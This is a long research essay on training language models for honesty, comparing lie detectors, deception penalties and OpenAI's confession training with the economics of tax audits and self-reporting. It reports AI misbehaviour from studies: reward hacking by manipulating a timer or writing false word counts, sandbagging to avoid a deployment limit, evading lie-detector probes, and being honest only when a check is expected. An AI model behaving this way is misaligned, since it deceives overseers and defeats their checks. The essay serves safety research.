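Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model to be more honest while trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another language model played the buyer. The penalty depended on how far the conversation had moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth:

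(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages from the seller.

Suppose the house has five features that are either present or absent, and the buyer starts 50% sure that each is present, so the buyer's beliefs are a total of 2.5 away from the truth. If four messages from the seller leave them 3.5 away, the penalty is 0.25. This measure can catch true statements that mislead, which Cundy and Gleave's definition leaves out. It also agreed with human ratings of deception better than the four other measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tried.

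Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the deception measure to run from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42 before reinforcement learning, and the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions scored 0.49. After reinforcement learning, the score fell to 0.11, and the seller's success at its task fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The researchers don't consider this a significant sacrifice, and results varied widely between conversations, but it is a loss of nearly a quarter. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced the deception score only to 0.25 but didn't reduce task success.

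As Hollinsworth and colleagues point out, this method assumes that the true answers are available throughout. The grader knew the facts about the house in every conversation, so the scheme resembles a tax office that audits every return. The experiment shows that penalising deception can work when the truth is known, but not whether a detector would stay accurate under the same training. Abdulhai and colleagues also judged the finished model by the measure they had trained it on, so the score wouldn't have revealed whether the seller had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

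### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* comes closer to the disputed case, because probes supplied the reward and nobody looked up the truth during training. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, wanted to reduce *hallucinations*, the names and facts that a model invents. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more powerful model with web search, labelled examples of Gemma's claims and corrections, and the researchers trained their probes on these labels.

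During reinforcement learning, one probe found factual claims and another classified each as invented or not. The policy then had to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim. Two more probes, run on a frozen copy of the original model, graded the retractions and corrections. The final reward combined this grade with scores for clarity and relevance. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Grading everything with Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000.

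The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of the reduction came from running the probes alongside the model and inserting its corrections into the text as it wrote. The original model hallucinated about 31% less with the same help and no training. When the trained model answered without help, it hallucinated only 10% less than the original.

The probes seem to have withstood the training. Gemini graded the policy's corrections and retractions higher as training went on. The grading probes also worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's, though the researchers checked this in only one run. The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it hadn't reduced its errors by becoming vague. The researchers conclude that the model's behaviour was easier to change than its representations, but in its own summary Goodfire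 calls the result "only a first data point".

They credit the frozen copy with keeping the policy from evading the probes. But the policy's text can still mislead a probe. In one of the paper's examples, a probe scored a failed correction 0.785 out of 1. Both the probes and the final evaluation also relied on Gemini's labels, so any consistent mistakes by Gemini would have gone unnoticed.

Hallucinations are probably easier to train away than lies. Nothing else in Goodfire's reward favoured keeping an invented name, and a policy that couldn't supply the right one could still score well by retracting the claim. But the assistant that denies the filter incident would have to give up the reward for good news to tell the truth. Goodfire's experiment didn't test whether a probe stays accurate when the policy can gain that much reward by fooling it.

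### Training a model to lie detectably

Training a model to make its lies easier to detect can still damage the detector. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment of this kind. The "Most Forbidden Technique" is a nickname for training a model against the tools used to monitor it.

The experimenter trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, then trained the model itself to reduce the probe's errors, with a KL term to preserve the rest of its behaviour. In earlier attempts without that term, the model quickly stopped producing coherent text.

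After the training, the probe was better at recognising lies in role-playing scenarios that neither it nor the model had trained on. But it was worse at recognising other kinds of deception, such as false answers to factual questions when the model had been told to be dishonest. Limiting how much the training could change the model reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. The experimenter gives five-to-one odds that the training had strengthened some feature of the role-playing data unrelated to deception.

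This experiment used one small model, and the experimenter described it as mainly a learning project. But the training rewarded lies the probe could detect, so the probe's deterioration was not caused by the model learning to evade it. A developer who tested the probe only on more role-playing scenarios would have concluded that it had improved.

### What would change each side's mind

Supporters and opponents of rewarding a detector's score directly agree that this training can make the detector unreliable. They disagree about how much optimization pressure that takes and whether the developer would notice in time. Opponents think monitors provide scarce evidence about what a model is doing, and that a developer shouldn't risk losing it for a better training signal. Supporters think a developer can limit the pressure with a KL penalty and check the results with a detector that wasn't used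 to train the model. The evidence that such limits work is encouraging, but Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models would accept a strong KL penalty.

Opponents of rewarding a detector's score directly would have good reason to change their minds if the method passed a test in which lying earns reward. Researchers would add the detector's score to the reward, use about as much reinforcement learning as commercial models receive, and then audit answers at random. The method would pass if lying fell sharply and a held-out detector still caught about the same share of the remaining lies as before. Redwood would like OpenAI to test directly whether grading chains of thought removes rare signs of bad intentions, since different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds.

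Supporters would have to reconsider if the audit found that the model still lied and that the held-out detector now missed the lies too, even under the strongest KL penalty that left the model useful. A cheaper test would be to repeat Goodfire's experiment with an extra reward for confident, specific answers. If the probes' grades kept rising while independent fact-checkers found more invented claims, the original experiment probably worked only because inventing claims earned little reward.

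## Rewarding admissions instead of punishing lies

Many laws punish people less if they report their own offences. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less the punishment should be.

Suppose some factory owners save money by dumping waste in a river. Inspectors visit 20% of factories and fine dumpers 500, so an owner expects to lose 100 by dumping and does it only if it saves him more than that. The regulator now lets owners who report themselves pay 99 instead of risking the fine. Every owner who has dumped waste will accept, because he expects to lose 100 by keeping quiet. The offer hardly weakens deterrence, since the only additional owners who will dump are those who would save between 99 and 100.

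The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect the owners who come forward. If 100 of 1,000 owners dump waste and admit it, the regulator inspects 20% of the other 900, which means 180 inspections instead of 200. As with other audits, it has to commit to these inspections even though they will find nobody guilty.

Owners who dislike risk would pay more than 99 to avoid the gamble. If an owner has 1,100 and his satisfaction grows with the square root of his money, as the plumber's did, he would pay up to about 112. The discount should also shrink as the evidence against an owner grows. If investigators have an 80% chance of proving his guilt, he expects to lose 400, so he will accept a charge of 399.

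An owner might admit a small offence to hide a large one. Suppose the regulator charges 40 for a minor leak and 100 for deliberate dumping, and an owner whose report turns out to be false pays 500 in total. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the regulator should inspect

(100 − 40) / (500 − 40) ≈ 13%

of owners who report a leak, compared with 20% of those who report nothing and none of those who report dumping. A dumper who admits only to a leak pays 40 and has a 13% chance of paying another 460. That averages 100, the same as a full admission.

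Self-reporting also works when inspectors make mistakes. If they expose 90% of the dumpers they inspect and wrongly condemn 20% of the innocent owners, a silent dumper expects to lose 90 and an innocent owner 20. A charge of 89 for confessing would lead dumpers to confess, but not innocent owners. If the charge were below 20, innocent owners would confess too.

In practice, many offenders stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discounts are often too small, and that some people underestimate the risk or don't know they have broken a rule. Others know they are unlikely to be caught. An owner with a hidden pipe that cuts his risk of being caught to 2% expects to lose only 10 by staying silent, so he won't report himself and pay 99.

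### How a model earns a reward for confessing

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a related scheme for language models. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a *confession* is a second output in which a model reports its own misconduct, and that only its honesty affects its reward. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a user's request. A reward model scores the answer as usual, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
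2. A separate message asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. Another reward model, the *judge*, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. The training algorithm applies this score only to the confession, so an admission can neither lower nor raise the reward for the answer.

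According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confessions in 25% of training episodes and didn't train the model on the task itself in those episodes.

The judge has to use the request, the answer and the confession to work out whether the answer broke a rule. The researchers didn't show it the model's chain of thought. Barak and colleagues, four of the researchers behind the scheme, explain in replies to readers that showing it to the judge didn't seem to help much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if future models' reasoning became unreadable.

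The factory regulator's charge of 99 still deters most dumping. OpenAI imposes no penalty when a model admits to cheating, and rewards the admission. The model also keeps any reward it got by cheating, so it has as much reason to cheat as before. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to find misconduct. Other training would have to prevent it.

### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it 12 tests designed to provoke misconduct. In one, the model had to write a program that would take essentially no time to run, which is impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reproduces an example in which a model passes programming tests by manipulating the timer, then admits this in its confession.

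*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misconduct in 11 of the 12 tests. Particle News' *openai tests confession channel to get ai models to admit misbehavior* gives an average confession rate of 74.3%, so about a quarter of the misconduct went unconfessed.

OpenAI's headline figure of 4.4% is the probability that the model misbehaves and then doesn't confess, averaged over the tests. This probability will be low on any test where the model rarely misbehaves, even if it never confesses when it does.

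*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination.

| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also falsely confessed in about 21% of the answers that contained none. If a developer used confessions as a detector, τ would be about 93% and φ about 21%.

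That φ would be a problem in ordinary use, where misconduct is presumably rarer than in tests designed to provoke it. If 1% of answers contained a hallucination and the two rates stayed the same, 1,000 answers would produce about 9 true confessions and 205 false ones. False admissions may be less common for other kinds of misconduct. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even before confession training, when the model had behaved well, it usually reported this correctly or didn't mention the misconduct.

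Their follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name an instruction it had broken and less likely to express uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved.

The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it did worse at confessing. In most of its failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues think confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. To establish the motive, researchers can repeat the test without mentioning the limit and see whether the score rises.

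### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that learns to cheat on its answers might also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. The researchers tested this by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have. One asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were not that length.

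As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. But the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak and colleagues explain this with a programming example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model with a fake solution, so cheating earns more on average. When the model is then asked to confess, suppose a false denial would also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the judge would accept 90% of admissions that show exactly how the model cheated. Admitting would then earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for denying.

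In confession training, the model keeps the reward it earned by cheating whether it admits the cheating or denies it, so that reward doesn't affect which report scores better. In ordinary training, an admission might lose the model its reward for the answer, which would give it a reason to lie. Confession training removes that reason, and admitting the cheating earns more than denying it as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

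Barak and colleagues expect judges to manage this because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The word-count task suits their argument well, since a judge can confirm an admission by counting the words in a single sentence.

### Misconduct that the judge cannot recognise

Some admissions are much harder to check. A reader of Barak and colleagues' post imagines a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of detecting this on its own. If the model explains what it did, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as wrong. If being caught and being misunderstood carry the same penalty, the model does better by leaving out the tampering and admitting a few small faults.

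To make the admission worthwhile, the developer would have to penalise a discovered omission more than 50 times as heavily as a misunderstood admission. Barak and colleagues reply that they are working on a heavy penalty for failing to report any tampering, and on giving the judge more computing power than the model it judges. The heavy penalty has the same weakness as Becker's rare fines, because the model would incur it only about once per thousand omissions. A better judge would help more, because it would catch more omissions and understand more admissions.

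The factory regulator prevents partial confessions by continuing to inspect owners who admit only to small offences. A developer could likewise send some confessions to a trusted reviewer, including some that the judge considered complete.

Another reader worries that the model will report what a human would conclude from reading the answer, rather than what it knows. If the misconduct is visible, the two reports match and training rewards both. If it isn't, a judge that relies on the same evidence as the human may prefer the false report. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*. Another reader complains that confessions only return to the starting point of a contest on that problem four years earlier.

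Barak and colleagues answer that a model can't predict perfectly what the judge will believe, so admitting the misconduct is safer. This argument is plausible when the judge is about as capable as the model. It is less convincing as the model gets better at predicting the judge's mistakes, or as its misconduct gets too subtle for the judge to understand. The weak-judge experiment doesn't settle this, because its judge could easily verify the admissions.

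Developers could also train on tasks with subtle ways to cheat that they already know about. The judge could then reward admissions it would otherwise have missed. This would help with other tasks only if the honesty carried over to them, and a capable model might recognise which tasks the developers had planted.

### Errors that the model misses or invents

Even a perfect judge can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. Factory owners likewise fail to report violations when they don't realise that the law regulates a chemical they use.

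A small independent reproduction of the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, supports this explanation. After 100 training steps, the share of texts that followed the length rule had risen only from 5% to 10%, but the confessions had become more truthful. In a separate test on models without confession training, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt told the models to number every word before reporting. These models could evidently report accurately but often hadn't checked.

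The reproduction is weaker evidence that honesty is the easiest way to satisfy a fallible judge. A word-counting program scored the confessions, so the model couldn't have earned anything by deceiving the program. The model also hadn't discovered the trick with the numbers by itself, because the researcher had to tell it to write a word count after each sentence. It wrote the requested number whether or not that number was correct.

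After training, the confessions stayed honest when the model's instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against it. But the model admitted only about 3% of its failures when instructed to always claim full compliance.

Models also confess to things they haven't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers implanted quirks in models and tested whether other models trained from them would confess to those quirks. A control model with no implanted quirk still produced a specific, alarming confession. Control models tended to claim they were trying to maximise user engagement or collect data, and the details depended largely on the question. None of this training used OpenAI's scheme, but the results show that a detailed confession can be entirely made up.

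A factory owner won't pay 99 to confess to something he didn't do. Confession training has no such penalty for confessing, so only the judge's score discourages a false admission. If the judge is more likely to accept admissions than claims of good behaviour, the model may learn to confess too much. But the training wouldn't encourage it to misbehave in order to have something to confess, because the reward for a confession isn't applied to the answer.

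### Acting on what a model admits

A developer who reads that a model cheated will want to stop the cheating, and the obvious way is to cancel the reward for the answer. Suppose the cheating earned a reward of 1, the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials as before, and the training algorithm credits the model with the total reward for the answer and the report.

| What the developer does | Average total if the model admits | Average total if it denies |
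|---|---|---|
| Leaves the reward for the answer alone | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Cancels that reward after an admission | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Takes back 0.7 after an admission and audits 20% of denials | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In the second row, the model earns more by denying. In the third, the model loses 2 if its denial fails an audit, which averages 0.4 per denial, so the developer can penalize admissions somewhat and still get them. The model keeps 0.3 of what it earned by cheating. To cancel the whole reward and still get admissions, the developer would have to audit more than 30% of denials.

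The developer could keep the two rewards separate, as OpenAI does, and lower only the reward for the answer after an admission. Training then wouldn't reward a denial directly, but it would favour misconduct that the model doesn't confess. Suppose a model has two ways to cheat, each earning a reward of 1, and confesses to the first 95% of the time and to the second 10%. If every admission cancels the reward, the first method earns 0.05 on average and the second 0.9. Training will push the model towards the second, and most of its cheating will go unreported. SOLiD can go wrong in the same way when lies that the detector misses keep their reward.

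The ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away misconduct selects for dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, harmless ones. OpenAI has a similar reason for not penalising a model's chain of thought.

Developers can act on a confession without penalising the answer it describes. One reader of Barak and colleagues' post suggests treating confessions as bug reports. If a model admits that it passed a programming test by exploiting a flaw, the developer can fix the test so that the trick no longer earns reward, whether or not the model confesses to it again. The developer can also use confessions to monitor a model after release and block an answer when the model admits to breaking a rule.

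Barak and colleagues regard confessions as a supplement to the chain of thought for monitoring. A confession answers specific questions, so it may leave out misconduct that nobody thought to ask about. They gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought or both, on tests that mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though the confession sometimes helped. They expect confessions to work better on tests of reward hacking.

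Confession training changes the parameters the model uses for its ordinary answers, so it could make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model writes its answer.

Releasing a model that confesses on request also creates a security problem. One reader of Barak and colleagues' post had persuaded more than 20 models in a hacking competition to reveal restricted information by imitating an official request for it. Barak and colleagues agree that a released model would have to confess only when asked in the system message, which the operator controls. They add that a confession generally needn't contain restricted information, and that they want to study the method further before deploying it.

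## Testing whether the trained honesty is genuine

A developer who trains a policy with audits, a detector or confessions still has to test whether it became honest. A low score from the training detector doesn't show that it did, because a policy that lies but evades the detector also scores low. One such policy lied in 93% of its answers after SOLiD training. The developer needs tests that an evasive policy would fail.

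| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of answers | The policy rarely lies on questions like these | It still lies, and is evading if the training detector catches a smaller share of its lies than before |
| Apply a detector kept out of training | The policy is honest, or its lies get past both detectors | It tells lies that the training detector misses |
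| Fit a new probe to the finished policy | The new probe finds no lies that the old one missed | The policy's activations still reveal lies, but the old probe no longer detects them |
| Invite other kinds of lie | Its honesty extends beyond the training questions | It learned to avoid only some kinds of lie |
| Remove every sign of a check | Its honesty doesn't depend on expecting a check | It is honest only where it expects one |

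The audits should come first, because the developer can't judge a second detector or a new probe without some lies that a person has already identified.

### Finding lies without a detector

Suppose the reviewer compares 300 randomly chosen answers with the log, without seeing the detector's scores. If she finds no lies, the policy probably lies in fewer than 1% of such answers, since a policy that lied 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of producing 300 answers without a lie. She would have to read about 3,000 answers to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

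For questions without a log, the developer has to find out what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues asked trivia questions without any pressure to lie and kept only those that the model answered correctly. For hidden beliefs, they used tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. They trained one model to believe that its user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine form. On new, similar tasks, models with a trained belief about gender acted on it 60% or 78% of the time, depending on the base model. Even a firm belief wouldn't produce 100%, because a model can complete some of the tasks without using the belief.

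This method can confirm only beliefs that a model reveals in at least one setting. A model that concealed a belief in every setting would never get into the test set, so the tests may overstate how well detectors work.

Using a second language model to decide which answers are lies can give very misleading results, as EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, shows in its retrospective. It selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It then attached the same reply to all 120, in which the model says it doesn't know the answer. This reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest.

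Three judge models nevertheless scored a false reply above a true one in 66–76% of pairs. They apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. A smaller model's success or failure on a question predicted the label even better, at about 82%. A judge like this may do well on trivia, but it can't recognise a lie about the faulty filter unless it has read the log.

### Choosing a second detector

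A detector kept out of training is useful only if it can catch lies that the detector used in training misses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for 16 kinds of deception. The scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were highly correlated, at about 0.85. If a developer trained a policy against the white-lie probe, the exaggeration probe would therefore be a poor independent check. A judge that reads the answer and the log would be a better check because it uses different evidence.

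The developer should also run the second detector on lies that the audits found. If it misses those lies, its failure to flag the other answers is not evidence that they are honest.

Fitting a new probe to the finished policy is difficult because it requires many examples of the policy lying. If the reviewer found three lies in 300 answers, the developer will probably have to instruct the policy to lie to get enough examples. But a probe fitted to instructed lies may not detect the lies that the policy learned to tell in training.

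### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues measured this difference. They first tested four detectors on instructed lies from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between accuracy and capability ranging from 0.41 to 0.71.

Then they trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. For example, some invent academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and others deliberately do badly at maths when the question is in English. They fitted a separate set of probes and classifiers to each model, using examples in which it was instructed to be honest or deceptive.

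The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of truthful answers it passes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is an illustrative calculation of what the median score would imply if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers.

| What the detector uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training | Trained lies caught if φ is 1% |
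|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1% |

The probe in the first row still scored a trained lie above a truthful answer in about 75% of pairs, so a badly placed threshold caused part of its failure. A developer would need labelled examples of the policy's own lies to correct the threshold. A badly placed threshold can also distort the results of ordinary tests. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of this type of probe and corrected an apparent error in how the threshold was set, τ fell from 96% to 73%.

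The "did you lie?" probe gives the clearest sign that training itself made the lies harder to detect. It scored 0.85 when instructions made a model conceal what it believed about the user's gender, but much lower when training had produced the same concealment. The other two did badly in both cases, so they may be unsuited to this kind of lie.

A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

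A new probe's failure to find lies is therefore weak evidence of honesty, at least when the developer trained the probe on lies that models were instructed to tell. None of the 13 models had been trained against a detector, and a model that had been could be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". They think detectors may still help as one auditing tool among several.

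### Other kinds of lie

A policy that admits the filter incident might still invent a source, deny having information it has, or leave out the most important fact. The developer should test for each of these and audit the answers, because a detector that works on one kind of lie may fail on another.

Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. On the easiest collection, it scored a deceptive answer above an honest one in 98% of pairs. On the hardest, which came from the MASK benchmark, it did so in only 37%, below the 50% expected by chance. The average was 69%, and the best single probe they found as a replacement raised it to 72%. Picking the best probe for each collection raised it to 80%, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

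Probes trained on examples from the same collection were almost perfect on nine of the ten collections. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the answers, but a probe needed labelled examples of the right kind to find it. The probes may also have learned quirks of each collection that have nothing to do with lying.

In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The app company's assistant has a similar role, so a probe like this might flag it as deceptive for admitting the incident.

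EleutherAI's probes had similar trouble during the competition, often doing well on the practice data and then dropping towards chance on the test. EleutherAI later ran five of them on a wider range of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed scores on at least one. If a developer relied on a reversed probe, a lying policy would score better than an honest one.

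### Whether every detector should face optimisation pressure

These studies left out the hardest condition, in which someone trains a model against the detector. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), by FAR.AI's staff, describes how about 25 researchers discussed standards for evaluating detectors that February. One proposal was that researchers document how a method holds up under such training. It received two votes as a must-have, five as nice to have, and nine for neither.

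Participants argued that robustness to optimisation is a major, separate research question, and too much to expect of a typical paper on lie detection. One suggestion was that a paper need only make clear whether it claims its method is safe to train against. Documenting how a method transfers to other data was far more popular, with 12 of 15 votes for "must-have".

The participants may still have thought robustness important, despite the vote. In another session, the highest-rated idea for testing detectors was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without setting off the other team's monitor. It is also reasonable to exempt the inventor of a detector that will only monitor finished models. But a developer who trains a policy with a detector applies the pressure herself, so she needs to run the test even if the inventor didn't.

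### Taxpayers after an audit

A policy that tells the truth in audits may do so only as long as someone might check. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic economic model of tax evasion is little help in understanding how people behave after an audit. Tax records provide some evidence, though.

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied a British programme that selected more than 53,000 tax returns at random for audit. They compared the people selected with similar people who were eligible but not selected. An audit brought in £826 on average from the return it examined, and another £1,230 over the next five years because people reported more. The effect had almost disappeared by the eighth year. In the version published in 2023, Advani and colleagues attribute 60–65% of the revenue from audits to people reporting more afterwards.

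It could look as if the audits had made people more honest for a while. To find out, Advani and colleagues compared three explanations:

- If people had come to expect heavier penalties, the effect should have been permanent.
- If they had come to expect more audits, it should have faded at the same speed for every kind of income.
- If the tax office had learned what they earned, it should have lasted longest for steady income, where an old figure is still a good guide.

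The results fit the last explanation best. About 80% of the effect on reported pension income remained six years after its peak. The effect on self-employment income and dividends had nearly disappeared after three years. These estimates are imprecise, but among people who had two kinds of income, the effect also persisted more for the steadier kind in eight of ten comparisons. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their reporting, and they did so whether or not they paid a penalty.

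The audits seem to have made later lies easier to catch without making people more honest. A plumber whose pension the tax office has seen can't convincingly report only half of it next year, but he can still claim fewer cash jobs than he had. The study measures reported tax, so it can't directly show how much people still hid.

An audit could also make people less honest. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, a study of random audits in Norway, describes an "approval effect", in which an audited taxpayer concludes that the tax office is unlikely to detect future evasion. Advani and colleagues found no drop in reporting after an audit, even among people whose returns had passed it. A policy in training may be more vulnerable to this effect, because each lie that passes the check earns a reward.

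### Honesty that nobody enforces

Some people tell the truth even when nobody can catch them. In a common experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that amount of money. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but can estimate how many did. If 600 people roll, about 100 should get a six. If 180 report a six, about 80 of the other 500 have lied.

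*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people lie surprisingly little. This finding makes it more plausible that honesty explains some of the income that Danish taxpayers declared when no third party had reported it.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out why people tell the truth. The main motives seem to be a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest. Someone with only the second motive might avoid claiming a six because it looks suspicious, even if there were no penalty for lying, but claim one if he were sure that nobody would ever read his report.

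Penalties may weaken such motives. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine for late parents. Lateness increased significantly at those six and didn't fall when the fine ended. The usual explanation is that parents began to treat the fine as the price of extra care and no longer felt obliged to be on time (summarised in the abstract of a follow-up study by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019). Economists call this *crowding out*.

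Arriving late isn't lying, and ten day-care centres are a small sample. But if the same thing happens with reports, a weak penalty could be worse than none. Suppose the plumber declares his cash income out of duty, and the office introduces a fine so small that pL is well below g. The fine can't deter him, and it may persuade him that evasion is just something he pays for. Removing the fine might not restore his sense of duty.

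Penalties could replace a language model's general habit of honesty with a habit of avoiding detected lies, even if the model has no sense of duty to lose. The 93% rate of lying after SOLiD training doesn't show this, because the labellers' preference for good news would have encouraged lies even without a detector. To test for crowding out, a developer could train two copies of an honest model on the same questions, penalising detected lies in only one. If that copy lied more than the other on questions the detector didn't cover, the penalties would be the likely cause.

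### When the model sees no sign of a check

A model's honesty shouldn't wear off over time the way an audited taxpayer's might, because its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again. But the model might be honest only where its reports could be checked, like the audit firms in Gujarat that reported accurately only where engineers might repeat their readings.

Cooney and colleagues cite earlier work in which advanced models behaved strategically during evaluations. They warn that a capable model might recognise a test of a lie detector, tell lies that are easy to detect, and save subtler ones for real use. They knew of no study that had examined this directly for lie detection. One hidden behaviour that they trained into models is to praise a user's work uncritically if the user appears to be a researcher at Anthropic, and to give everyone else balanced feedback. An Anthropic researcher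 who tested such a model under her own name would get a false picture of how it treats the public.

The simplest test for such behaviour is to ask the same question with and without signs of a check. In one version of the app assistant's instructions, a reviewer with access to the log reads every answer, while the other version doesn't mention a reviewer. If the assistant admits the incident equally often in both, mentioning the reviewer made no difference, but if it does so only in the first, its honesty depends on the check. A version stating that nobody will read the answer is less useful, because real instructions rarely include this and the model might take it as a sign of a test.

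A model may recognise test questions even when they look ordinary. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and answers those truthfully, but lies in 20% of its other answers. The test would then show a lying rate of only 2%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a perfect result. If the reviewer audits 300 answers and finds no lies, but the model recognised 270 of the questions as tests, only the other 30 answers show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. It could lie almost 10% of the time in real use and still have a 5% chance of passing.

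The developer usually doesn't know how many questions the model recognised as tests. The model's written reasoning may mention a test, but the model could also recognise one without writing that down. Asking the model isn't reliable either. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many models in earlier lie-detection studies, gave unreliable reports about itself.

A developer can avoid the problem by auditing answers from real use. She draws a random sample of past conversations and has the reviewer compare the answers with whatever records exist. The model can't recognise these questions as tests, because users asked them for their own reasons.

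But by then the model is in use and some of its lies may have done harm. The audits are also least informative about rare situations. If only one conversation in 100,000 gives the model a strong reason to lie, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including one. The developer would have to search for such conversations or construct them, and the constructed ones may again look like tests.
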